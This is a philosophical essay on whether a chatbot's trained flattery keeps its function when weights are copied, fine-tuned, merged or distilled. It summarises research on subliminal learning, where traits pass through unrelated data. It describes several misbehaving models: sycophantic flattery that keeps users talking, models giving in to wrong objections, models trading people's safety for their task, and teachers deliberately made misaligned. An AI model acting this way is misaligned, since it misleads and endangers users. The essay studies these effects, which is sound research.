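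Functions depend on copying, not branding, so a product's name is a poor guide to its function. Millikan used the 1969 Plymouth Valiant as an example of a kind whose members have a common origin, and Matthen replies that branding matters too. If Chrysler had sold a slightly modified Valiant in Australia as the Dodge Dingo, it would not have been a Valiant, and neither would an exact copy that Brazilian imitators sold under the Valiant name. Branding does not affect function in this way. The flattery keeps its function if a thief sells the teacher's weights under a new name, but if the company reuses the teacher's old name for unrelated weights, they inherit nothing from the teacher.

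### Functions that lapse

All this assumes that a function, once acquired, lasts as long as the copies do. Buller quotes a 1993 formulation in which Millikan requires only that selection favoured the trait "at some point in this history". This is awkward for vestigial traits. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) describes the human appendix as a relic that once housed bacteria for digesting cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. If selection at any time is enough, housing those bacteria is still the appendix's function.

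On Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, a trait's functions are the effects that led to its maintenance during recent episodes of selection. He thinks the propensity theory is mistaken to look to the future for functions. Schwartz quotes the full 1994 definition in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999). It covers only parts of "biologically real systems", so we have to relax that restriction before applying the definition to chatbots.

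Suppose the company withdraws the teacher and stores its weights for ten years. The flattery persists only because the storage preserves every number. Godfrey-Smith admits, in a passage that Schwartz quotes, that many claims about functions will be false if traits persist mainly through "various kinds of inertia". A digital archive is a nearly perfect case of inertia, so on his account the flattery loses its function once the training is no longer recent.

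When the function lapses depends on what counts as recent, which Godfrey-Smith does not define. According to Schwartz, Paul Griffiths, who holds a similar theory, defines it as a period long enough for a useless trait to begin to degenerate, given the population's size and mutation rate. An archive that corrects its own errors has practically no mutations, so a useless habit would never degenerate there. By this measure, the teacher's training always counts as recent and the function never lapses. This seems more sensible than counting years, since a seed that lies dormant for a century does not seem to lose its functions.

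Flattery can lose its function more easily in a copy that is used daily. Suppose the licensee keeps choosing its copy over rivals solely because the copy finds programming errors. The flattery survives because it depends on many of the same weights as the coding skill. Schwartz describes a similar case in mice. Biologists disabled a gene called Syk to study its role in the immune system, but most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels also needed the gene. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its effect on blood vessels rather than on immunity. On the modern history theory, the copy's coding skill has a function, but its flattery is now only a side effect of keeping the weights for coding.

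Schwartz uses such cases to argue against the modern history theory. A useful trait may vary too little for selection to act on it, and selection can reduce the variation by favouring organisms whose development resists the effects of mutations. Biologists would then rarely know whether selection had recently favoured a trait, even in the case of feathers for flight. Schwartz proposes that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently contributed importantly to survival and reproduction. The recent contribution need not involve competition with an alternative.

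The difference matters for a companion app that has run on one copy of the teacher for years and whose owner has never considered another model. The model's flattery keeps users subscribed, and their fees keep the app running, but there has been no recent selection. The table shows whether flattery still has the function of keeping users talking under each account, assuming the original training is no longer recent.

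| Copy of the teacher | Selection at any time | Godfrey-Smith | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for ten years | Yes | No | No |
| Kept only for its coding skill | Yes | No | No |
| The only model a companion app has used | Yes | No | Yes |

Schwartz's version looks better for judging manipulation. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, the app's flattery would stop being manipulative merely because its owner had never compared it with anything else, even though the app still kept subscribers in the way it had learned to. But Schwartz's version also has a gap: if the company restored the archived weights, their flattery would have no function until it had again helped the product survive, even though the first users would receive the same compliments before then.

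### One set of weights in two settings

Under the propensity theory, the habit's function in the copy depends on the copy's prospects. The invented figures below give the probability that each company will keep the habit at its next review.

| Setting | Flattery keeps users talking | Flattery does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Code-review tool | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

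People pay for the companion app because they enjoy the conversations, so flattery is more likely to survive there if it keeps users talking. The firm behind the tool judges each version by the number of finished reviews, and programmers who stay to chat finish fewer, so the same effect makes flattery less likely to survive in the tool. On the propensity theory, flattery therefore has the function of keeping users talking in the app but lacks that function in the tool, although the weights are identical.

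Godfrey-Smith discusses a trait of fruit flies that helps in one place and harms in another. Heat speeds up their development and produces smaller adults, but flies need to be large where the air is dry, because small ones lose moisture too quickly. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid, so the flies grow large in the dry areas, where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the same metabolism makes the flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that this metabolic effect has the function of adjusting size, even in the Middle Eastern flies, because it is an unavoidable result of their physiology. That reason does not apply to the teacher's flattery, which training selected because it kept users.

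If selection at any time is enough, the flattery has its function in both settings, because in both copies it comes from the same rewarded habit. The theories therefore disagree about the code-review tool even though, unlike Swampman, both copies have a history. Suppose the tool tells a programmer that her faulty code is elegant, and she releases it. An etiological theorist of this kind can say that the praise is there to keep her talking, because that is why the teacher learned it. A propensity theorist will say that it is a leftover the firm has reason to remove. Both descriptions seem right, but Pepp and her colleagues' account of manipulation favours the historical one.

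Godfrey-Smith's theory can eventually agree with the propensity theory. When the copy is first used in the tool, its training may still be recent enough to give the flattery a function. If the firm then keeps the copy for a few years solely for its coding skill, the flattery loses any such function.

The propensity theory also has to settle whose decision counts. Suppose one owner runs both products on the same weights and makes a single decision about them, giving the app a weight of 70% and the tool 30%. The chance of keeping the habit is then

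- if flattery keeps users talking: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71
- if it does not: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63

Under this joint decision, flattery has the function of keeping users talking, even when the user is a programmer. If the owner swapped the weights given to the two products, the figures would be 0.59 and 0.67, and the function would disappear. Whether a compliment to a programmer has a function would therefore depend on how much the owner cares about a different product. Bigelow and Pargetter concede that "natural habitat" is ambiguous for domestic animals, and it is at least as ambiguous for model weights that serve two products. Assessing function separately for each product is more useful, but it describes what would happen if the owner decided about each one separately.

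### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants

After copying a model's weights, companies often change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If a firm fine-tunes the teacher on legal documents and the flattery survives unchanged, the habit has the same ancestry as before. If the firm penalises flattery and halves it, what remains still descends from the rewarded habit. It keeps its function if selection at any time is enough to give it one, but on Godfrey-Smith's theory it probably has none, because recent selection has worked against it.

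Suppose fine-tuning leaves the model praising code, which the teacher never did. This could be the old habit of flattery in a new form, with the same function, or a new habit that needs its own history to have a function. Schwartz notes a similar problem in biology, where it may be unclear whether evolution has modified one structure or added another, and doubts that any formal rule for dividing animals into traits is possible. With a model, developers could at least run a test by applying the same fine-tuning to a version of the teacher from before it learned to flatter. If that version did not praise code afterwards, the new praise would depend at least partly on the old habit.

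Compression may slightly change nearly every weight in a model while changing its behaviour little. A common method stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16. A model that flattered before compression may still flatter afterwards, and its flattery still depends causally on the original model's. The compressed model therefore counts as a reproduction in the respect that matters, and it can inherit the function without having identical weights.

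A merged model is derived from more than one earlier model. In the simplest method, developers average the corresponding weights of two models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same original. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the teacher flatters in 60% of its answers, a related plain-spoken model does so in 10%, and the merged model does so in 30%. If merging two plain-spoken models would have given 10%, the teacher accounts for the other 20 percentage points, or two thirds of the merged model's flattery. But nobody could tell which individual compliments came from the teacher.

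Inheritance has become a matter of degree here, but that isn't necessarily a problem for an etiological theorist. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, accepts that copying is imperfect and that kinds held together by copying often have vague boundaries. Her examples include animal species and Californians, who form a very rough kind partly because they copy one another's behaviour. Garson also mentions the view that functions come in degrees, but for a different reason, which is that a group can be more or less of a population. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a function must then either allow degrees of manipulation or choose a threshold, and the history of the weights doesn't determine where that threshold should be.

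A propensity theorist does not have to measure ancestry. If the merged model's flattery makes a companion app more likely to keep using the model, then the flattery fully has the function of keeping the model in use, even if none of the flattery came from the teacher.

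## What a distilled student takes over from its teacher

Unlike a merged model, a distilled student may contain none of its teacher's weights, because its developers can start from a different model. Any behavior it takes over from the teacher must then come through the teacher's outputs.

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so a token with a higher logit is more probable. Distillation adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities are like the teacher's.

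### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation has two common forms. In one, the teacher writes an answer and the developers record the probability it gave to every possible token at each position. The student reads the same text and produces its own probabilities. The training procedure then measures how far apart the two sets are, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they agree. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give the formula for this loss, and differentiating it yields a simple rule. In one full step, each of the student's logits moves by

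teacher's probability − student's probability

In a simplified example, a whole answer is a single choice between flattery and a plain reply. The teacher flatters with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.2.

- The student's logit for flattery moves by 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7.
- Its logit for a plain reply moves by 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

Before the step, the flattery logit was 1.39 below the plain one, since ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The step raises it by 1.40 relative to the plain one, so the student now flatters with a probability of about 0.50. Two more steps raise this to about 0.69 and then 0.77. The steps shrink to zero as the student approaches 0.9.

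This calculation doesn't include the effect of flattery on users. When the developers trained the teacher by reward, flattery kept becoming more likely as long as it earned more than the average. The student's probability of flattering stops at 0.9 however well flattery works. If users came to hate compliments halfway through the distillation, that probability would still rise to 0.9. The teacher's past rewards matter only because they made the target 0.9, and a teacher that had arrived at the same probabilities by accident would produce the same student.

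### Learning from written answers

Developers who are distilling another company's model often cannot see its probabilities, because all they can buy is its answers. They then use the other common form of distillation, which is supervised learning on those answers. The same rule applies, except that the procedure treats whatever the teacher wrote as having probability 1 and everything else as having probability 0. A flattering answer therefore raises the student's flattery logit by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a plain answer lowers it by 0.2. Since the teacher flatters nine times in ten, the average change is

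0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70

which is the same as before. Written answers give the student the same lesson on average, but a noisier one, because each answer shows one choice where the probabilities would have shown how the teacher weighed all of them.

This form also lets the developers intervene. If they delete the flattering answers and train on the rest, every remaining example reduces the student's tendency to flatter. One might expect this method to remove any unwanted habit that the developers can recognise in the text.

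### Scoring the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. Askin and colleagues used a version in which each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In the example, the teacher gives a flattering answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. A flattering answer therefore scores ln(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 and a plain one scores ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, so the student learns to flatter more.

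This training looks very much like reinforcement learning and likewise depends on variation, because a student that never flattered would give the teacher no flattery to score. But the score measures likeness to the teacher, not success with users. Once the student flatters with probability 0.9, as the teacher does, flattering and non-flattering answers both score ln(1) = 0 and the training has no further effect.

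Askin and colleagues compared all three procedures. They trained ordinary language models to give bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine. Each misaligned model then taught a fresh copy of the original model, using harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers, another model removed any that were still bad. The table shows how often the students of Llama-3.1-8B teachers later gave answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. The teachers gave such answers in 83.3% of tests and the original model in 6.7%.

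| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

All three procedures passed on much of the misbehaviour. Maths problems passed on far less of it than general prompts did, even though there were about six times as many maths problems. The topics on which the students misbehaved depended mainly on the teacher. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues had one model write the answers and a different one supply the probabilities. The student gave bad medical tutoring more than 60% of the time when the probabilities came from a model that had learned to give it, whichever model had written the answers, and less than 10% of the time when they came from a model that had learned to summarise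 sports texts badly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Those students picked up habits that hardly appeared in their training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues had described this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment's basic four-step design.

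1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves owls.
2. They ask this teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of random numbers, and discard any answer that refers to the trait.
3. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

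As a control, a second student learns from numbers written by a model without the trait, because training on any number lists might change a model's answers about animals. In the owl experiment, students of the teacher that preferred owls named owls more than 60% of the time, against about 12% for comparison models, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and students of misaligned teachers became misaligned. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals are simplistic traits and that more complex ones need further study.

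Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes it as showing that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student's weights in a direction aligned with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. A toy model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its fondness for owls depends on a alone. Training the teacher to love owls raises a by 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. The student is trained only on the numbers. Gradient descent changes both weights equally until the student's numbers match the teacher's, so a and b each rise by 0.05. The student's fondness for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's did.

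The general argument has the same form. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd. To see whether the step goes the teacher's way, we multiply it by d:

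dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts were about. The result holds only for small changes, and it doesn't establish how far the student moves.

The theorem also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A model whose fondness for owls depended on −b would become less fond of owls by learning the same numbers. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally failed to pass from teachers to students built from different base models. The theorem suggests that a student that shares a flattering teacher's base model may become more flattering, even if its developers train it only on code the teacher wrote.

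### What the student learns

The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers can carry something as specific as a fondness for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in a certain direction when added to its internal activity as it reads or writes.

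They obtained the teacher's vector by comparing the model's average internal activity with and without the instruction to love a given animal. They obtained the student's vector by comparing the model before and after it learned from the teacher's numbers. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. Interventions showed that the vectors did much of the work:

- When Blank, Bhatia and colleagues removed the vector from a teacher while it wrote its numbers, its student acquired almost none of the trait.
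- When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the student did acquire the trait.
- When they undid the change along the student's own vector, more than half of its new behaviour disappeared.

The account also explains some failures. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's preferences when added to it directly, and students did not acquire those preferences either. The account also explains why transfer fails between different base models. A vector has some effects that any reader would recognise, such as talk of owls, and others peculiar to one model, such as slight shifts in its choice of numbers. Filtering leaves only the peculiar effects, which do not pass the preference to a model with a different internal arrangement. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues concede that the vector does not account for the whole effect.

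They found the effect only when they trained students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further and regard the effect as a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced it while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the model's standing instructions. One student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. If flattery passed on in this way were equally sensitive to instructions,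 a company might remove much of it just by rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

### Where transfer fails

The September 2026 replication by van der Weijden and colleagues used three open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B acquired its teachers' preferences strongly, Gemma 3 4B less so, and Ministral 8B hardly at all. Preferences for politicians transferred more readily than preferences for animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for them. Preferences transferred less well through lists of chess moves than through lists of numbers.

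Traits can also change between teacher and student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes experiments with 30 favourite colours, in which a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes increased the student's preference for a similar colour more than for the same one. If habits of speech transfer in the same way, a test for flattery alone could miss a student that had learned a related habit, such as agreeing too readily.

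A teacher's preference can sometimes pass to a student with a different base model. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on number lists in many different ways. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student. When the two differed in their starting weights and in the order of their early training data, only 19% did, and the typical increase among those was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when the models were the same. On-policy distillation transferred preferences between different models more easily, passing on a fondness for bears in 26 of 30 pairs.

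Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher's present preference does not fully determine what it passes on. They taught several models to favour bears by training them on documents that stated the preference. When they moved the statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. This complicates the earlier arithmetic, because although the teacher's history reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities, it can do so through all of them, not just the 0.9 for flattery.

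A trait that the student does not pick up may still leave traces in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method that searches for the instruction that best predicts a given set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction it recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some data from which students had learned no preference. An auditor with a student's training data could use such a method to look for a teacher's habits that are not visible in the text.

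### Dispositions in ordinary answers

Companies distil models to pass on abilities, so correct answers to ordinary questions are a more realistic test than number lists. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same model, Qwen3-32B. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people when avoiding it would interfere with its task, and the other tended to avoid the risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen then trained students from three other models, each on only the correct answers from one version.

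The students got better at the questions and also took on their teacher's disposition. In tests where a model managing an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. Students built from Ministral 8B, which had learned almost nothing from number lists, shifted in the same directions, so resistance to one kind of data evidently does not protect a model against another. The shifts were weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and one of the three students then behaved almost the same with either teacher.

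The students learned part of the disposition from a small share of the tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different tokens, often common words like "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, the difference between the two Qwen students shrank by 29%, and the difference between two students built from another model, Granite, shrank by 59%. Removing the same number of other positions did not have this effect.

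Developers can reduce such inheritance with little loss of the abilities they want. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised students early in training for departing from the original model, then gradually relaxed the penalty. The students learned from worked maths solutions written by teachers with a favourite animal. The penalty cut the average rise in the students' probability of naming that animal from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points, while the gain in maths scores fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

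### Persuasive habits

Only a few studies have directly measured a persuasive habit in students, and they concern sycophancy. In Vir and Bhatnagar's *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), the teacher was a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, that had learned to agree with users' false statements. The student started as a version that had learned to correct them. After training on only 250 of the teacher's number lists, the student gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, because GPT-2 is poor at conversation and a program scored the answers by measuring similarity between texts.

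A better study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), examined the real training process of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly and then objected, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that a textbook disagreed. During one stage of training, the rate at which the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one rose from 12% to 32%.

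At that stage, the developers trained OLMo 3 on pairs of answers to make it favour one over the other. In 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody judged these answers individually, because the developers assumed the large model's would be better. The large model also happened to give in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank, Ying and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

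The data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. Blank, Ying and colleagues searched for the most suspicious examples with a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce the sycophancy. They concluded that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

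Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in predicted the student's rate well. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between large and small models. Training on pairs also teaches the student what distinguishes one teacher from the other, so it isn't strictly distillation. When Blank, Ying and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with pairs. That smaller rise is the better guide to the student in this report's example, although that student can learn flattery more easily because the answers it imitates contain it.

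No published study seems to have tested whether students inherit a teacher's ability to change people's minds or a tendency to manipulate them. In the nearest evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on unusually persuasive conversations, but the models became hardly more persuasive. A student may therefore copy a teacher's flattering style without having the same effect on users. To test this, researchers would have to let people talk to both models and compare how their opinions or decisions change.

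OLMo 3 also shows that a model can acquire a habit from another organisation's model, since the Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Another example is SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open programming model trained on records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that it took over the whole range of actions that Claude used. OLMo 3's training data is public, so anyone can check that it contains hardly any examples of a model giving in to a user who is wrong. But an investigator would need Alibaba's training records to find out why Qwen3-32B gives in so often.

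## Whether the teacher's function passes to the student

A student model that flatters like its teacher may or may not have inherited the function of the teacher's flattery. Butlin discusses the related question of whether a system can become an agent by imitating one. Suppose a program learns to play a video game by reinforcement learning, and ends up following a rule that assigns a button press to whatever is on the screen. Engineers who know the rule can use supervised learning to train a second program to follow it, until the two play identically. Butlin concludes that the second program isn't an agent, because agency depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions. Others conclude from such cases that a system can be an agent without reinforcement learning.

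When an early jump led to a high score ten moves later, reinforcement learning made the first program more likely to jump early. Supervised learning only compared each of the second program's button presses with the correct one, so it did not respond to the later score. Butlin grants that in a sense the second program also jumps early for the sake of the score, since the score explains why the first program does. But the score explains the second program's jumps only through the origin of its training data.

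On this view, a model that has stopped learning can still be an agent, because its dispositions came from the right kind of process. An exact copy of the teacher's weights would therefore presumably have whatever goals the teacher has, while a student would have none, even if the teacher, copy and student all gave the same answers.

### Goals and functions

Butlin's argument concerns goals, and on his account a thing can have a function without having a goal. Supervised learning can stabilise a feature because of its effects, so the student's flattery has a function. Training stabilised the flattery because it brought the student's answers closer to the teacher's, so its function seems to be to match the teacher. Goldstein and Levinstein would presumably agree, because they hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the training loss, and in distillation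 the loss measures only how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's.

This leaves open whether the flattery also has a second function inherited from the teacher. Butlin has good reason to require that a system with goals has itself learned from consequences, since he wants to explain what makes the whole system an agent. Functions don't seem to require this. A newborn's heart has not learned from pumping blood or yet been selected over another heart, but it still has the function of pumping blood because of its ancestors.

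### Inheritance by copying

Millikan's first clause gives a function to copies of things that performed it. Kiritani (2008), in *Naming and Normativity*, quotes the full version from 1984, which has three conditions. Applied to the student's flattering answers, they are roughly these:

1. Some ancestors of these answers kept users talking.
2. They did so partly because they were flattering, and flattering answers kept users talking more often than other answers did.
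3. That difference is part of the explanation of why the student's flattering answers exist.

The teacher's answers during its training meet the first two conditions, and the third seems to hold too. Flattery kept more users than plain answers did, so training made the teacher flatter users nine times in ten, and distillation then gave the student nearly the same rate. If plain answers had kept more users, both models would now answer plainly.

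None of these conditions requires the final copying step to favour flattery because of its effect on users. Millikan's requirement applies to the lineage, which must have survived because of a correlation between its distinctive traits and their effects. Similarly, the enzymes that copy DNA reproduce a gene for sharp eyesight no more faithfully than a useless one, but the gene's effects influence which animals live long enough to breed. In the chatbots' case, rewards had already shaped the teacher before distillation began. The student's training did not respond to consequences, which settles Butlin's question about goals but doesn't seem to prevent the student from inheriting a function.

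### Functions that come from the training process

Millikan's second clause covers things too new to have ancestors exactly like them. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism whose function is to match the skin to its background. On an unusual leaf, this mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. The new pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which it derives from the mechanism that made it (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013, *Millikan and Her Critics*).

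Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defines derived functions more exactly. Suppose a device has the function of making an item and also some further function. The item acquires the further function if

1. the device performs it by first making the item, and
2. the device made this item in at least roughly the way it normally makes such items.

A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that directs other bees to it. The mechanism behind the dance has the functions of producing the dance, sending other bees towards the nectar and bringing nectar home. The dance acquires the last two of these functions.

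Millikan applies the idea to learning by imitation. A baby sea otter learns to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the learning mechanism has the function of making the baby disposed to eat sea urchins. The state it creates in the baby then has the derived function of making the baby collect and eat them. If the mother eats abalones, the baby acquires a state with a different derived function.

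Distillation is much like the otter's learning. Engineers use it to make a student answer as its teacher does, so when the teacher flatters, one function of distillation is to make the student flatter. Butlin also accepts that forms of learning have functions of their own, which come from natural selection or from design. But the function that the student's flattery derives from distillation depends on what distillation is for beyond producing a good imitation. The company in the example wanted a competent product. The flattery would then have the derived function of helping to serve customers competently, and it fails to do this when the student tells a woman that a bad business plan is brilliant. Keeping users talking would be a derived function only if the company had distilled the teacher for that purpose.

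Under Roloff's definition, the student's flattery cannot derive the function of keeping users talking from the teacher's flattery. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other, so anything they produced in performing one function would not acquire the other. Similarly, the teacher did not keep its own users talking by supplying examples for a student. The second clause can give the student's flattery a function, but usually not the one that matters for manipulation.

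Garson objects to derived functions in general. He argues that Millikan first denies functions to things that do not reproduce, then needs an extra distinction to restore some of those functions. Roloff replies that the distinction adds nothing. If a chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to the background, then on a green leaf that mechanism has the function of turning the skin green, and hiding the chameleon is the next stage of the same process. Roloff's reply seems right, and it applies equally to a training procedure whose function is to match whatever teacher it has.

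Garson and Papineau also offer drug-taking as a counterexample. They deny that it has a derived function because the drug releases dopamine directly, so the learning mechanism has not worked in its normal way. Roloff answers that the mechanism has worked in nearly its normal way, and that this is enough. On this lenient standard, even a student that became more flattering by learning from a flattering teacher's number lists could have a derived function, although habits normally pass from teacher to student through text that displays them.

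### The case against inheritance

Papineau (2002) notes that lineages of copies often have something that eliminates unfaithful ones, such as proof-readers for documents or natural selection for species. Natural selection removes mutants because they do worse than their rivals, whereas a proof-reader corrects any departure from the original, even one that improves the text. Distillation resembles proof-reading, since it would treat a plain answer from the student as an error even if that answer would have kept users talking longer. On the view that a habit's function is whatever led a process to keep it, the student's flattery has only the function of resembling the teacher.

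Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce partly because of precedent, not because the patterns are intrinsically better for some task. The student's flattery looks like a convention in this respect, since the student flatters because its teacher did. But precedent need not be the whole explanation, as the teacher flattered because flattery kept users talking.

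A harder case for the copying clause is a fraudster's letter that the police reprint in a training manual because it cheated so many people. The reprint descends from letters that cheated people, so it seems to meet all three conditions, yet it is there to teach police officers. A defender of inheritance can reply that the reprint has both functions, cheating and teaching, and that the manual merely keeps it away from victims. This reply is a little strained for the letter, but less so for the student, because its owner lets it flatter the same sort of people the teacher flattered.

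The student's weights may also produce the flattery in a different way from the teacher's. Tang and Yen found that dispositions can pass to students in other model families, which do not share the teacher's internal organisation. This difference alone doesn't seem to matter, because the student only has to reproduce the behaviour. Two people who use the same word have different brains, and Millikan still counts one person's use as a reproduction of the other's.

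Whether the function passes to the student depends on which features of the behaviour the student reproduces. Under the copying clause, the ancestors must have performed the function partly because of the properties that the copy shares with them. Suppose the teacher complimented users when they were about to leave, and this kept them there, while compliments at other times had no effect. A student that learned the phrases but used them at random times would lack the property that made the compliments work, so the function would not pass to it. This could easily happen, because models that imitate another model's outputs do not necessarily acquire the abilities behind them. An investigator could test for it by comparing when the two models flatter people, as well as how often.

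### Four students

The arguments for and against inheritance have different implications for students with different histories. The table omits derived functions and assumes that each student copied the relevant features of its teacher's flattery. The last column shows what follows from the propensity theory once a company is selling the student.

| Student | If functions pass by copying | If selection must act on the student itself | Propensity theory |
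|---|---|---|---|
| Its teacher earned rewards by flattering | Keeping users talking | Resembling the teacher | Keeping users talking, if this makes the company likelier to keep the habit |
| Its teacher flattered by a fluke | None inherited | Resembling the teacher | The same |
| It learned from answers that users approved of | Winning approval | Winning approval | The same |
| It is the tenth in a chain of students | Keeping users talking, unless the function has lapsed | Resembling the ninth student | The same |

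In the first case, what the propensity theory implies changes when the student goes on sale. Distillation would increase the student's flattery whether or not the flattery kept anybody talking, so the flattery does not have the function of keeping users relative to distillation.

A teacher might flatter only because of the random order of its training examples, even though flattery never earned more reward than plain answers. Its student then has no function of flattering to inherit by copying. The second clause depends less on the teacher's past. Roloff points out that a device without functions cannot give any to its products, but here the device is the distillation procedure, which has the same function whatever teacher it copies. Similarly, if an otter had begun to eat abalones by accident, her baby would still acquire a state with the derived function of eating them. Under the propensity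 theory, the students of the two teachers also have the same functions, provided that they behave alike and work in the same setting.

However, the student of a teacher that flatters by fluke could acquire the function if another company distilled the teacher because its flattery had made it popular. The student's flattery would then descend from answers that kept users talking, and would exist because those answers had that effect. The company would have made the selection when it chose to distil that teacher, even though the training afterwards rewarded only resemblance.

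### Answers chosen for approval

Developers often choose a student's examples by their quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common method, rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers, a second model scores them, and developers then use ordinary supervised learning on the best. Suppose that users do the scoring, and that the fluke teacher flatters in 60% of its answers. Users approve of 80% of the flattering answers and 40% of the plain ones. Out of 1,000 answers,

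- 600 are flattering, and users approve of 480 of them;
- 400 are plain, and users approve of 160 of them.

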